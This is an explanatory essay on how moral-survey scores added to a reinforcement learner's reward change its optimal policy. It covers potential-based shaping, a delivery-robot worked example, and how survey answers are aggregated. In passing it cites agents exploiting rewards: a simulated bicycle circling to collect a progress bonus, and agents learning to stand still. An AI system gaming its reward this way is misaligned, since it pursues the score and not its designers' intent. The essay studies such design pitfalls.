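# How reward terms built from moral surveys change a reinforcement learner's optimal policy

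## Rewards, optimal policies and scores taken from moral surveys

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number produced by a rule the designer writes, such as points for winning a game or bringing a parcel to the right door, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total. Anything the rule leaves out has no influence on what the agent learns, and designers usually leave out moral considerations. One remedy is to survey people on how good or bad particular actions are, average their answers, and include the average in the reward alongside the points for the job. How that addition changes the agent's best course of action is partly a mathematical question, and stating it properly requires a few definitions.

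### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model of a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, probabilities for where each action leads from each state, and a reward for each step. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, explain that "Markov" means the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and the action the agent chooses, not on how it got there. If the history should matter, say because a robot has already bumped into somebody on the way, the designer has to include that fact in the state. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that one can always do this by enlarging the set of states.

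A policy is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each state. An agent that follows a policy collects a series of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return is their sum, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 two steps later. One can also read γ = 0.9 as a 10% chance, at every step, that the task ends. Murphy gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends, and it gives the agent a reason to reach rewards sooner. Murphy illustrates the second reason with a small corridor that has a reward at one end. With γ = 1, a step away from the reward scores as well as a step towards it, because the agent can always come back later.

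An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return under a given reward function, where "expected" means averaged over the chance events in the task. There may be several such policies. Knoks and Slavkovik describe agents that follow them as rational only in the narrow sense of being efficient at the goals someone has specified for them, so calling a policy optimal is not praise. Real learners can also miss the optimum, and some common algorithms are guaranteed only to reach a local optimum. Optimal policies are still the place to start, because a good enough learner will reach one.

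### A robot with one parcel

In an invented example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, a delivery robot stands at a depot with one parcel. Delivering it gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode (one run of the task). Every other action, including waiting, gives a reward of 0. The short route takes two steps, one into a crowded square and one from there to the customer's door. The long route takes four steps along empty back streets. The robot can also wait in any state for any number of steps.

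With γ = 0.9, the short route has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. On the long route the 10 arrives after three empty steps, so the return is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. A robot that waits for ever gets 0. The optimal policy is therefore to go through the crowd. The long route loses by 1.71, and all of that comes from discounting: with γ = 1 both routes would return 10. (The formula above leaves the first step undiscounted. One of Murphy's own worked examples discounts it too, which here would turn 9 and 7.29 into 8.1 and 6.56 and leave the order as it was.)

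### Why designers want a moral term

That reward of 10 does not reflect what it is like to stand in a square while a machine pushes through. Wu and Lin (2018) give starker examples in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*. An agent whose goal is to get a drug might rob the pharmacy, and one that minimises travelling time might pass an injured person without helping. Neither agent has malfunctioned, because its reward depends only on getting the drug or saving time and includes no penalty for the harm.

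The obvious fix is for the designer to write in the penalties by hand. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) takes this approach in a simulated world with a bridge, where the agent incurs a penalty if it pushes a person off. For one obligation that is manageable. Wu and Lin object that there are far too many obligations for this. A supermarket shopping robot ought to help elderly customers, assist lost children and report wet floors, and a designer who set out to build a robot that shops will hardly think of all that, let alone put a sensible number on each item. What counts as decent behaviour also depends on the situation, so a list that was right last year may be wrong now. (Their own remedy takes its moral signal from data on how people behave, with no survey involved.)

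A survey addresses perhaps half of this objection. Respondents set the numbers instead of the designer, which helps if the worry was one engineer's private opinions. But somebody still has to list the actions for respondents to rate, and an action that nobody thought of gets no rating unless the designer has some way of guessing one.

Changing the reward is the popular approach. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024), a review of work on ethical behaviour in reinforcement learners that had appeared by early January 2024, lists 22 papers that modify the reward function and eight that modify the policy function. It also lists 13 papers that take their moral standard from human values or evaluations, which it classifies separately from the classical ethical theories. Knoks and Slavkovik reconstruct the reasoning behind this trend: moral good and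 evil are goals like any others, so a designer can give them their own reward function or include them in a single overall one. They find this reasoning sensible, but object that work based on it often leaves unclear when an agent's behaviour would count as moral.

### From ratings to reward

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, collected moral ratings and used them to reward an agent. They rewrote 50 descriptions from a published collection of ethical scenarios as actions an agent could take, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office." Twenty people rated how ethical each action was, from 0 (very bad, immoral) to 100 (very good, virtuous), and the mean rating became the action's score. The agent then made 1,000 choices, each from ten randomly drawn actions, and its reward was the chosen action's score plus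 a little random noise. Actions that scored below 50 counted as bad.

The same experiment bears on the problem of actions nobody has rated. The agent learned from 25 of the actions and then chose among the other 25 based on how similar they were to the ones it knew. When the measure of similarity came from human judgements, the agent picked bad actions about 18 times in 1,000. When the measure was the length of the description, a deliberately poor choice, it did so about 438 times in 1,000. So an agent can extend ratings to unrated actions if it groups actions roughly as people do. The experiment doesn't show how far, because all 50 actions came from a single category of a single dataset. Wynn and colleagues also stress that the raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States, and they warn against using their data to judge whether a model is moral.

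This setting is simpler than the robot's in two ways. The ratings were the whole reward, so the agent had no separate task that could conflict with them. The experiment was also a multi-armed bandit, a decision problem in which an action has no effect on which situation comes next, so the agent does best by always picking the highest-rated action available. In a Markov decision process, actions affect what the agent can do afterwards, so it may accept a bad rating now for a reward three steps later, or collect a mildly good rating over and over.

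When an agent has a job to do, the designer can add a survey term to its task reward. Let R be the task reward and M the survey term, which gives each state and action a score computed from the respondents' answers, most simply by taking their mean. The designer picks a weight λ, and the agent maximises R + λM. Suppose that respondents to the robot survey use a scale from −1 to +1, and that on average they rate entering the crowd −0.6 and everything else, including waiting, 0. On a scale from 0 to 100 with 50 as the neutral point, −0.6 would be 20.

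The agent's reward is now R + λM, so its return is the task return (the discounted sum of R) plus λ times the survey return (the discounted sum of M). The robot enters the crowd on its first step, so the −0.6 is not discounted.

| Policy | Task return | Survey return |
|---|---|---|
| Short route through the crowd | 9 | −0.6 |
| Long route by the back streets | 7.29 | 0 |
| Wait for ever | 0 | 0 |

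The weight λ works as an exchange rate between deliveries and disapproval, and the survey doesn't determine its value. Respondents said how bad it is to enter a crowd, but they weren't asked how many parcels would make up for it. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) considers agents that spread their credence, or degree of belief, over several ethical theories. It lists among its unsolved complications how to make a principled trade-off between reward functions that have no common measure. A survey term raises the same problem, since one reward function comes from a business and the other from a questionnaire.

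Ratings of this sort may also be unable to express some kinds of moral judgement. Knoks and Slavkovik draw a distinction from recent philosophy between good and bad, which come in degrees and have a neutral point, and right and wrong, which do neither. A rating between −1 and +1 belongs with good and bad. A respondent who thinks that sending a machine into a crowd is simply forbidden can answer −1, but in R + λM that answer only subtracts λ from the reward, and for any finite λ a large enough task reward will outweigh it.

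### Two aims under one name

Adding something to a task reward goes by the name of reward shaping, and people do it for two quite different purposes.

One reason to add rewards is to speed up learning. The encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping* traces the technique to animal training and defines it as the use of supplementary rewards to make a problem easier to learn. The robot's only reward lies at the end of a route, so until it first reaches the customer's door it has no basis for preferring one action to another. A few extra points for getting nearer might shorten its search. But a designer who adds points for this reason wants the same final behaviour as before, only sooner, so the points should not alter the optimal policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, call cases where they do "bugs", and proved that supplements of one particular form,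 computed from a number attached to each state, leave the optimal policy unchanged.

The other purpose of shaping is to change the agent's behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, a paper about teaching a simulated two-legged walker, describes shaping as a positive or negative increment to the task rewards that encourages or discourages behaviours, which can describe a moral penalty as well as a training aid. Wu and Lin introduce shaping as a way to speed up learning, then use it to make agents behave more ethically. This shift in purpose is easy to miss because both uses add a new term to the old reward. A training aid succeeds if the agent reaches its old optimal policy in fewer attempts, but a moral term that left every optimal policy unchanged would not make a fully trained agent behave better.

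A designer adds the survey term λM to change behaviour, hoping that where respondents object strongly enough, the policy that is optimal for R will no longer be optimal for R + λM. This does not mean the policy should change every time somebody disapproves of an action. A rating of −0.6 is bad but not the worst possible, and the same respondents might accept the robot's action if the parcel held insulin.

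For a given R, M and λ, one can calculate which policies are optimal under R + λM and whether they differ from those optimal under R. But it may not be possible to tell from the survey respondents' average ratings whether they would endorse the difference. In the robot's case, they presumably had the back streets in mind as the alternative to the crowd, but taking the back streets and never leaving the depot both have a survey return of 0.

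## Potential-based shaping and why it cannot enforce a moral judgement

A designer who has survey scores for the robot's actions still has to decide how to add them to the reward. Potential-based shaping is unsuitable for a moral term because it cannot change which policies are optimal, and a moral term is meant to change them. Much of the advice on reward shaping favours this form because it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, advocate it for robots wherever possible. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, argue that anyone who takes shaping rewards from a language model should either use this form or justify doing otherwise.

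### The theorem and its proof

The designer begins by choosing a potential Φ, which assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task reward plus a shaping reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, suggests picturing Φ as the height of the land. The agent gains points by going up and loses them by going down, so it gains nothing overall by going in circles, as a simulated bicycle once did to collect a bonus for progress.

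Ng and colleagues proved that, whatever Φ the designer picks, the policies that are optimal for R + F are exactly those that are optimal for R. The proof is mostly cancellation. If the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂), and to every later term except the last. A sum that collapses like this is said to telescope. After T steps, all that remains is

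γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards 0 as T grows, provided Φ is bounded. If the task ends at step T, the designer sets the potential of the final state to 0, so this term is 0. In both cases, the discounted shaping rewards sum to −Φ(s₀). This sum depends only on the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

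The argument also works from any state in the middle of a run. The Q-value of an action a in a state s, written Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes a now and follows its policy afterwards. With shaping, this becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, so the best action does not change.

One can prove the same thing without adding up whole runs. The optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, which equates the value of an action with its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

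Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average. The result is

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation for a task with reward R + F, with Q − Φ in place of Q, so the optimal Q-values of the shaped task are the original ones minus Φ.

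The shift is the same for every policy, so shaping doesn't change the gap in value between any policy and the best one. The robot's long route is worth 1.71 less than the short one both before and after shaping. With γ = 1, the theorem also requires every policy to eventually end the episode. A robot that can wait forever would violate this condition, but it doesn't apply at γ = 0.9.

### The robot gets its penalty back

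Potentials belong to states, not actions, so the natural way to represent the respondents' −0.6 for entering the crowd is to assign it to the crowded square, with Φ(crowd) = −0.6λ and Φ = 0 everywhere else. The short route then looks like this.

| Step | Task reward | Shaping reward | Shaping reward, discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to crowd | 0 | 0.9 × (−0.6λ) − 0 = −0.54λ | −0.54λ |
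| Crowd to door | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − (−0.6λ) = +0.6λ | +0.54λ |

The robot loses 0.54λ on entering the crowd and regains 0.6λ one step later, which is worth 0.54λ at the start, so the short route still returns 9. Even at λ = 1,000, the robot loses 540 on entering, gets all of it back, and still goes through the crowd. If the designer had added the survey term directly, as λM, a weight of only 10 would have cut the short route's return to 9 − 6 = 3, below the 7.29 of the back streets.

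The robot recovers the penalty even if it never leaves the crowd. If it enters the square and stays there, it receives 0.9 × (−0.6λ) + 0.6λ = 0.06λ for each step it waits. Over an endless stay, these rewards, discounted to the step when it entered, add up to 0.54λ, again exactly what it lost by entering.

The designer cannot act on the respondents' objection by choosing a different potential. That would require a reward that ranks the route through the back streets above the one through the crowd, but both routes start at the depot, so shaping adds −Φ(depot) to each, whatever numbers the designer assigns to the squares. The same cancellation limits what people's judgements can reveal about a reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) found that if people only compare complete runs from a single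 starting point, even unlimited answers cannot distinguish a reward function from the same function plus a potential-based term.

### Terms of any other form

The theorem also covers shaping terms that cannot be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any Φ. For each such term, there are transition probabilities and a task reward for which adding the term makes optimal a policy that is suboptimal for the original task. Ng and colleagues write that these transformations "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the decision process.

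The theorem guarantees only that a term of any other form changes the optimal policy in at least one environment. The direct survey term λM is not potential-based, since the robot never gets its 0.6 back. At λ = 1 it lowers the short route's return to 8.4, which is still higher than the long route's 7.29, so the robot goes through the crowd as before. If the reward for a delivery is cut from 10 to 3 and nothing else changes, the short route returns 2.7 − 0.6 = 2.1 and the long one about 2.19, so the robot takes the back streets with the same term at the same weight. A designer who wants the survey to have an effect therefore has to give up the potential-based form, but doing so doesn't guarantee that their own robot's optimal policy will change.

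A designer who already knows the task reward can also add some terms outside the potential-based form without changing the optimal policies. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, use the simplest such term in a proof, a copy of the task reward. Adding it doubles every reward, so the optimal policies stay the same. This is consistent with Ng and colleagues' theorem, because the second half of the theorem concerns a term that stays fixed while the task reward varies.

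For a single known environment, Skalse and colleagues give the full list of changes that preserve the optimal policies. A new reward function has the same optimal policies as the old one exactly when it is possible to assign a number Ψ(s) to every state so that

E[new reward + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every action, with equality for the actions that were optimal under the old reward and for no others. Ψ acts as the value of each state under the new reward. Potential-based shaping meets this condition, and so does multiplying all rewards by a positive number, but so do many changes with no tidy formula.

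The direct survey term at λ = 1 leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Let Ψ be 8.4 at the depot, 10 in the crowd and 8.1 on the first square of the back streets. From the depot, entering the crowd gives −0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.4, which equals Ψ(depot), as the condition requires for the old best action. Taking the back streets gives 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 and waiting gives 0.9 × 8.4 = 7.56, and neither exceeds Ψ(depot), as the condition also requires. At λ = 10, no choice of Ψ meets the condition, because entering the crowd gives only 3 while the back streets require Ψ(depot) to be at least 7.29. A moral term must break this condition somewhere to change the optimal policy.

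To change the agent's behaviour, a moral penalty must also depart from the potential-based form somewhere the agent goes. Skalse and colleagues show that an optimal policy's behaviour in the states it visits can stay the same even if rewards elsewhere vary a great deal, provided they never make it worthwhile to leave the usual path. Respondents might give driving along the tram tracks the lowest possible rating, but if the robot already had no reason to go there, its behaviour will not change.

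### Where the guarantee breaks down

The proof relied on the last term of the sum disappearing. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) notes in a footnote that, in a task that ends, this happens only if the final state has a potential of 0. Suppose respondents dislike delivery robots altogether, and the designer gives the state "parcel delivered" a potential of −12. On its last step the robot now receives 10 + 0.9 × (−12) = −0.8. The short route returns −0.72 and the long route −0.58, while waiting for ever returns 0, so the optimal policy is now never to deliver the parcel.

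This result occurs because the episode ends at the door, before further shaping rewards can cancel the penalty. If the robot stayed in the delivered state, it would receive a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−12) + 12 = 1.2 per step. These rewards would have a total discounted value of 12 on arrival, enough to cancel the penalty. Using this effect to enforce a moral judgement amounts to changing the task reward for the final step, which the designer could do openly.

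Hounwanou and colleagues' results show the same problem. They ask a language model to rate, from 0 to 1, how close an agent is to completing its current subgoal, and use the rating (times a constant) as the potential. This is attractive because even badly wrong ratings would not change the optimal policies. To check this, they use a task with three states in a row. One action moves the agent forward, with a reward of 1 for reaching the last state. The other gives a reward of −0.1 and sends the agent back to the first state. With γ = 0.9, going forward twice has a discounted return of 0.9. It remains the best of the four possible policies under all four potentials they try, including one with values 10 to 20 times the base reward.

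When every state has a potential of 1, though, the table in Hounwanou and colleagues' paper gives a shaped return of 0.71. With a potential of 0 at the end, the return should be 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The difference is 0.81, or γ² × 1, so the final state evidently kept its potential of 1. Hounwanou and colleagues describe this leftover as a vanishing tail, but a two-step episode is too short for it to vanish. It is harmless here because it only adds to the reward for finishing. If the final potential were −2, however, going forward twice would return 0.9 − 1.62 = −0.72, and an agent could do better by moving back and forth between the first two states for ever, which would return about −0.47. (Both figures leave out the potential of the first state, which affects them equally.) Ratings between 0 and 1 cannot produce a negative potential, but average moral ratings on a scale from −1 to +1 easily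 can.

The full method has a further gap. The formula uses ratings of both the old state and the new one against the current subgoal, so after the agent finishes one subgoal, the next step subtracts a rating for a different subgoal and the two no longer cancel. An agent that scores near 1 on the old subgoal and near 0 on the new one would keep most of that point. The invariance therefore holds while the subgoal stays the same, and the three-state check could not have exposed the problem because it has no subgoals. The training pilot could not have exposed it either, because Hounwanou and colleagues switched shaping off to avoid querying the language model at every step, which would have taken weeks on their hardware.

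Potentials can also depend on actions, and these seem to suit a survey better because respondents rated an action. In the extension that Behboudian and colleagues describe, the shaping reward becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), and the Q-values shift by −Φ(s, a). That shift can differ between actions in the same state, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it picks the action with the highest value. If the designer sets Φ(depot, enter crowd) = −0.6λ and remembers to add it back, the robot behaves as if there had been no survey. If the designer forgets, the respondents' disapproval raises the value of entering from 9 to 9 + 0.6λ.

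Policy invariance also depends on the discount factor in the shaping formula. Jeon and colleagues found that including it made training unstable, so they set it to 1 in the shaping term while the learner still discounted at 0.99. They acknowledge that this means policy invariance is "technically sacrificed". If the delivery robot were trained this way, it would lose 0.6λ on entry and get 0.6λ back one step later, when discounting reduces the refund's value to 0.54λ. The robot would be 0.06λ worse off, a tenth of the penalty it would receive if respondents' ratings were added directly to the reward. In general, a fraction 1 − γ of the direct term remains, which is one per cent for the walking robot. A designer could get the same effect more transparently by adding λM with a small weight.

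All of this assumes that the potential stays fixed during training, which it doesn't if the designer repeats the survey halfway through and updates the scores. Versions of the theorem exist for changing potentials, but they require the formula to subtract the old state's potential as it was when the agent arrived there. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) also lists common parts of modern learning systems in which the guarantee holds only under certain conditions, including stores of past experience that the learner reuses and routines that rescale rewards during training.

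### What a moral potential does during training

A potential can still influence how the agent reaches an optimal policy. Wiewiora studies this influence in learners that keep a table of estimated Q-values and correct an entry after every step, as many learning algorithms do. One learner starts from some initial table and receives potential-based shaping rewards. The other receives no shaping rewards, but starts with Φ(s) added to each entry for state s. Given the same experiences, both learners make identical corrections at every step, so their tables always differ by Φ(s). Because this difference is the same for every action in a state, the learners behave identically under any rule that chooses actions by the differences between their values, which includes nearly all the usual rules.

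A moral potential is therefore a set of initial guesses, and experience overwrites them. For example, the delivery robot might have Φ(crowd) = −0.6λ, all other entries at 0, and a learner that completely replaces its old estimate at each step. The first time it enters the crowd, its estimate for entering drops to 0.9 × (−0.6λ) = −0.54λ. One step later it delivers the parcel and learns that the crowded square leads to a reward of 10. Its estimate for entering the crowd stays at −0.54λ until it enters again, when the estimate rises to 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the survey no longer affects it.

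If the robot explores very little, that second visit may not happen for a long time. A designer who stops training early could see the robot take the back streets, or wait at the depot, and conclude that the moral term works. More training would undo this behaviour. The designer cannot tell from a good score in a short test whether the reward favours the back streets or the robot just hasn't tried the crowd often enough yet.

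The potential is also a poor training aid. Ng and colleagues recommend a potential close to each state's optimal value, because a learner given the exact values would have almost nothing left to learn. In the delivery task, the crowded square is worth 10 and the depot 9, but the survey results lower the potential of the square. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing how much such underestimates can slow learning. If the initial values are below the true ones, a learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to first reach a goal. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time is only polynomial.

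Jeon and colleagues compared the two forms of shaping at a larger scale by training a simulated humanoid robot to run. They added three common shaping rewards, for an upright body, a given body height and well-aligned joints, either directly or in potential-based form. With tuned weights, both versions learned to run about equally well, and the potential-based version learned only marginally faster. They then varied each reward's weight from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. At high weights, the robot trained with the direct version gave up running performance to collect the shaping reward. The potential-based version's performance changed far less.

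For an engineer who cares about running, that is a real advantage, because it saves time on tuning. For a survey term the same result is bad news. The body-height reward had a target of 0.60 metres. Robots with the direct reward ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, and those with the potential-based reward at 0.639, so the direct version came much closer to what the designer had specified. Jeon and colleagues see the looser hold on the robot as a benefit, since the height was only there to help it learn. If the number had been a limit that respondents cared about, the looser version would simply have been worse at respecting it. (This isn't a clean test of the theorem, given the missing discount factor and the limits of training on such a complex system.)

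### Methods that make any bonus harmless

Advice from people rarely comes in the form of a potential, so researchers have looked for ways to use arbitrary bonuses without changing the optimal policy. One method tried to learn a suitable potential from the advice during training. Behboudian and colleagues found an error in its proof. In a grid of four squares where the advice rewarded moves away from the goal, the method settled on a bad policy. Their corrected version found the best policy, but it learned more slowly than an agent without advice, even when the advice was good.

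Policy-invariant explicit shaping is a simpler method. The agent learns one set of values from the task reward alone and a second set from the advice. When it chooses an action, it adds the two, with the advice values multiplied by a number ξ that starts at 1 and falls in equal steps to 0, after which the advice has no influence. In experiments, good advice sped up learning, and the agent still learned the optimal policy when the advice was bad.

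Suppose the designer uses the survey term in this method with λ = 10, and ξ falls by 0.02 per episode. At first the robot values the short route through the crowd at 9 − 6 = 3 and takes the back streets. By episode 37, ξ is down to 0.28 and the penalty to 1.68, which is less than the short route's lead of 1.71. If the robot's two sets of values are accurate by then, it goes back to the short route and stays with it, so the survey term keeps it out of the crowd for the first 36 deliveries.

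Forbes and colleagues' ADOPS (action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping) instead keeps the bonus on throughout training and adjusts it only where it would change which actions are best for the task. If the bonus would make a suboptimal action rank first, ADOPS lowers that action's bonus until the action ranks just below the optimal ones. If the bonus would make an optimal action rank below another, ADOPS raises the optimal action's bonus until the two are equal. Forbes and colleagues prove that this preserves the optimal policies when the values are exact. They also prove it for a practical version based on the agent's current policy, provided that training never settles on a policy that changing a single action would clearly improve.

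Applied to the survey term at λ = 10, the exact version of ADOPS perversely has the effect of penalising the robot for avoiding the crowd. Adding the survey term directly would give the short route a return of 3 and the long route 7.29. Because the long route is worse for the task, ADOPS has to reduce its return to below 3, so it subtracts slightly more than 4.29 when the robot sets off along the back streets. The robot then goes through the crowd.

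Forbes and colleagues designed the method for bonuses that reward exploration, so none of this is a defect in it. They tested it on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents need a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Earlier methods that preserve the optimal policy did worse there than the plain bonus. One of them subtracts the whole bonus at the end of the episode, and because of discounting the subtracted amount can grow by a factor of around 10¹⁹ in a game of 4,500 steps. Agents trained with it learned to stand still. Policy-invariant explicit shaping did well at first, then lost performance as the bonus faded and never recovered. All versions of ADOPS beat these methods, and one that phases in its corrections also beat the plain bonus by a statistically significant margin.

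In that game the score is the right standard, so a bonus that changes the best policy is a mistake to correct. Applied to a survey term, these methods would remove every change the term made to the robot's route, as if each were an error.

Potential-based shaping can still be used alongside a moral term. The theorem holds for any starting reward, including R + λM, so adding a potential-based F leaves the optimal policies of R + λM unchanged. The designer can therefore speed up learning without weakening the penalty. To do this, the potential should estimate the return still to come. In one of their grid experiments, where a move succeeds four times out of five, Ng and colleagues used −d/0.8, where d is the distance to the goal. For the delivery robot, a rough estimate based on the number of steps to the door would be enough, with the survey's −0.6 left in the reward itself.

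## Turning survey answers into a score for each action

The −0.6 in the robot's reward is an average of people's answers. Asking different people, wording the question differently or combining the answers another way would have given a different number, and a small difference can change the robot's route. With a weight of λ = 3, the short route through the crowd returns 9 − 1.8 = 7.2 and the back streets return 7.29, so the robot takes the back streets. It does this only while the score for entering the crowd is below −0.57. At −0.5, the short route returns 7.5, and the robot goes through the square again.

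### Whom to ask

Suppose half the respondents spend time in the square and half are customers. The people from the square rate entering the crowd −0.9 on average and the customers rate it −0.3, so the overall mean is −0.6. If the designer recruits through the delivery company's app and gets 60 customers for every 40 people from the square, the mean is −0.54. The short route then returns 7.38 and the robot drives through the crowd, even though each group's average rating is unchanged.

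The best-known attempt to build a decision system from moral opinions is *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017). It used 18,254,285 choices made by 1,303,778 volunteers on the Moral Machine website, which shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups the car should spare. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that visitors may know little about the dilemmas or answer in haste, but expect much of this noise to cancel out in the averaging. Random errors from haste probably do cancel out, but a bias shared by most visitors to such a website would remain, however many of them answered.

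Some of the same researchers also worked on a system for distributing donated food in Pittsburgh, whose voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many answered as many as 100 questions, and models of their preferences predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. That makes a small group of stakeholders easier to model, but designers would still have to decide whether it is the right group to ask. For the delivery robot, they would have to decide whether the customers count as stakeholders in what happens in the square.

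*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) shows how much the result of a vote can depend on who votes. Freedman simulated annotators with moral outlooks meant to resemble those of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, and had juries of 30 vote on possible answers to three questions. On gender equality, the answer picked most often was different for each century, and each jury's choice was the same under all four voting rules she tried. She set the outlooks by hand, so the result is an illustration, not evidence of what anyone in the 16th century thought.

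### Ratings or choices between pairs

A designer can ask people to rate each action, as Wynn and colleagues did, or to choose between two actions, as Moral Machine does. Choosing is easier, since a respondent doesn't have to decide what a rating of −0.6 means. But a choice shows only which action the person prefers, not by how much. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) discusses distortion, a measure of how much welfare can be lost without that information. Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the welfare of the best option and the welfare of the option that a voting rule picks from rankings alone. If each voter's utilities run from 0 to 1, the distortion of even the best voting rules grows as a polynomial in the number of options.

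To get numbers back out of choices, researchers usually assume that people choose with some randomness, and that they pick the better option more reliably the further apart the two are. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that someone chooses option i over option j is

exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)),

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the scores of the two options. A fitting procedure finds the scores that make the observed choices most likely.

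Scores of this kind measure how consistently people choose, not how much they care. If 60% of respondents prefer the back streets to the crowd, the gap between the two scores is 0.41. If 95% prefer them, the gap is 2.94, about seven times as large, even if every respondent thinks the crowd is only slightly worse. The second gap would act as a grave moral objection if it were added to the robot's reward. Noothigattu and colleagues make a similar criticism of a study on kidney patients, arguing that a 0.9 probability of preferring a young patient to an old one doesn't make the young patient nine times as valuable to society. Choices also determine only the differences between scores, so the designer still has to choose the zero point, which matters once an agent can collect scores repeatedly.

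### Coding the answers

Many questionnaires offer ordered categories such as "bad" and "very bad", which the designer must convert into numbers, and the choice of numbers can change which action scores higher. Suppose ten people rate two actions on a five-point scale. All ten give action A a 4, while six give action B a 5 and four give it a 2. A has the higher mean, 4.0 against 3.8. But the categories are only ordered, so the top one need not be exactly one point better than the next. If the designer codes the top category as 7 instead of 5, A's mean stays at 4.0 and B's rises to (6 × 7 + 4 × 2) / 10 = 5.0. B scores higher than A whenever the code for the top category exceeds about 5.33.

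The robot's score depends in the same way on how the answers are coded as numbers. Suppose that of ten respondents, four call entering the crowd "very bad", four "bad" and two "neutral". With codes of −1, −0.5 and 0, the mean is −0.6 and the robot takes the back streets at λ = 3. If the designer thinks "bad" is a fairly mild word and codes it as −0.3 instead, the mean is −0.52 and the short route returns 7.44, so the robot goes through the crowd.

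The median avoids part of the problem because it depends only on the order of the categories. B's median is the top category and A's is the one below, so B leads under either coding. But the median doesn't reflect how low the four dissenters' answers were. B would still have led if they had chosen the bottom category. A survey term also has to be a number, so the designer has to code the median category before adding it to the task reward.

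Averaging also hides disagreement. If half the respondents rate an action −1 and half rate it +1, its mean is 0, so the agent gets the same reward for it as for an action that everyone rates 0. A designer could lower the scores of actions whose ratings vary widely, which would make the agent avoid contested actions. But this favours the people who object over the people who approve, and the survey answers don't justify that.

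### Combining people

Noothigattu and colleagues described each outcome in Moral Machine by 23 features, such as how many people of each type would die and whether they were crossing legally. For each voter, they estimated the weights on these features that best explained the voter's choices. They then averaged all 1.3 million sets of weights into a single summary model, which can score any outcome, including one that Moral Machine never showed.

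The last step is formally a vote. When the car faces a dilemma, the summary model generates a distribution of rankings of the possible outcomes, and a voting rule picks the winner. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of rule hardly matters. Under their model, any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in somebody's ranking, will select the option with the highest average score. This makes the system fast, but it also reduces the vote to averaging. The theorem applies to the summary model, which has a single centre of opinion, though a real population may have two.

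In their main test, Noothigattu and colleagues measured how much this summary loses by comparing its choice with the result of a Borda count over rankings drawn from the individual models. A Borda count gives each option a point for every option ranked below it. Across 3,000 test cases, the two methods agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures don't measure whether the individual models were right, and the researchers note that they could not check what the real voters would collectively have chosen. The real voters had made about 14 choices each. In a simulation where the researchers knew the voters' true weights, the summary picked the correct winner 84.3% of the time with 30 choices per voter and 92.4% with 100.

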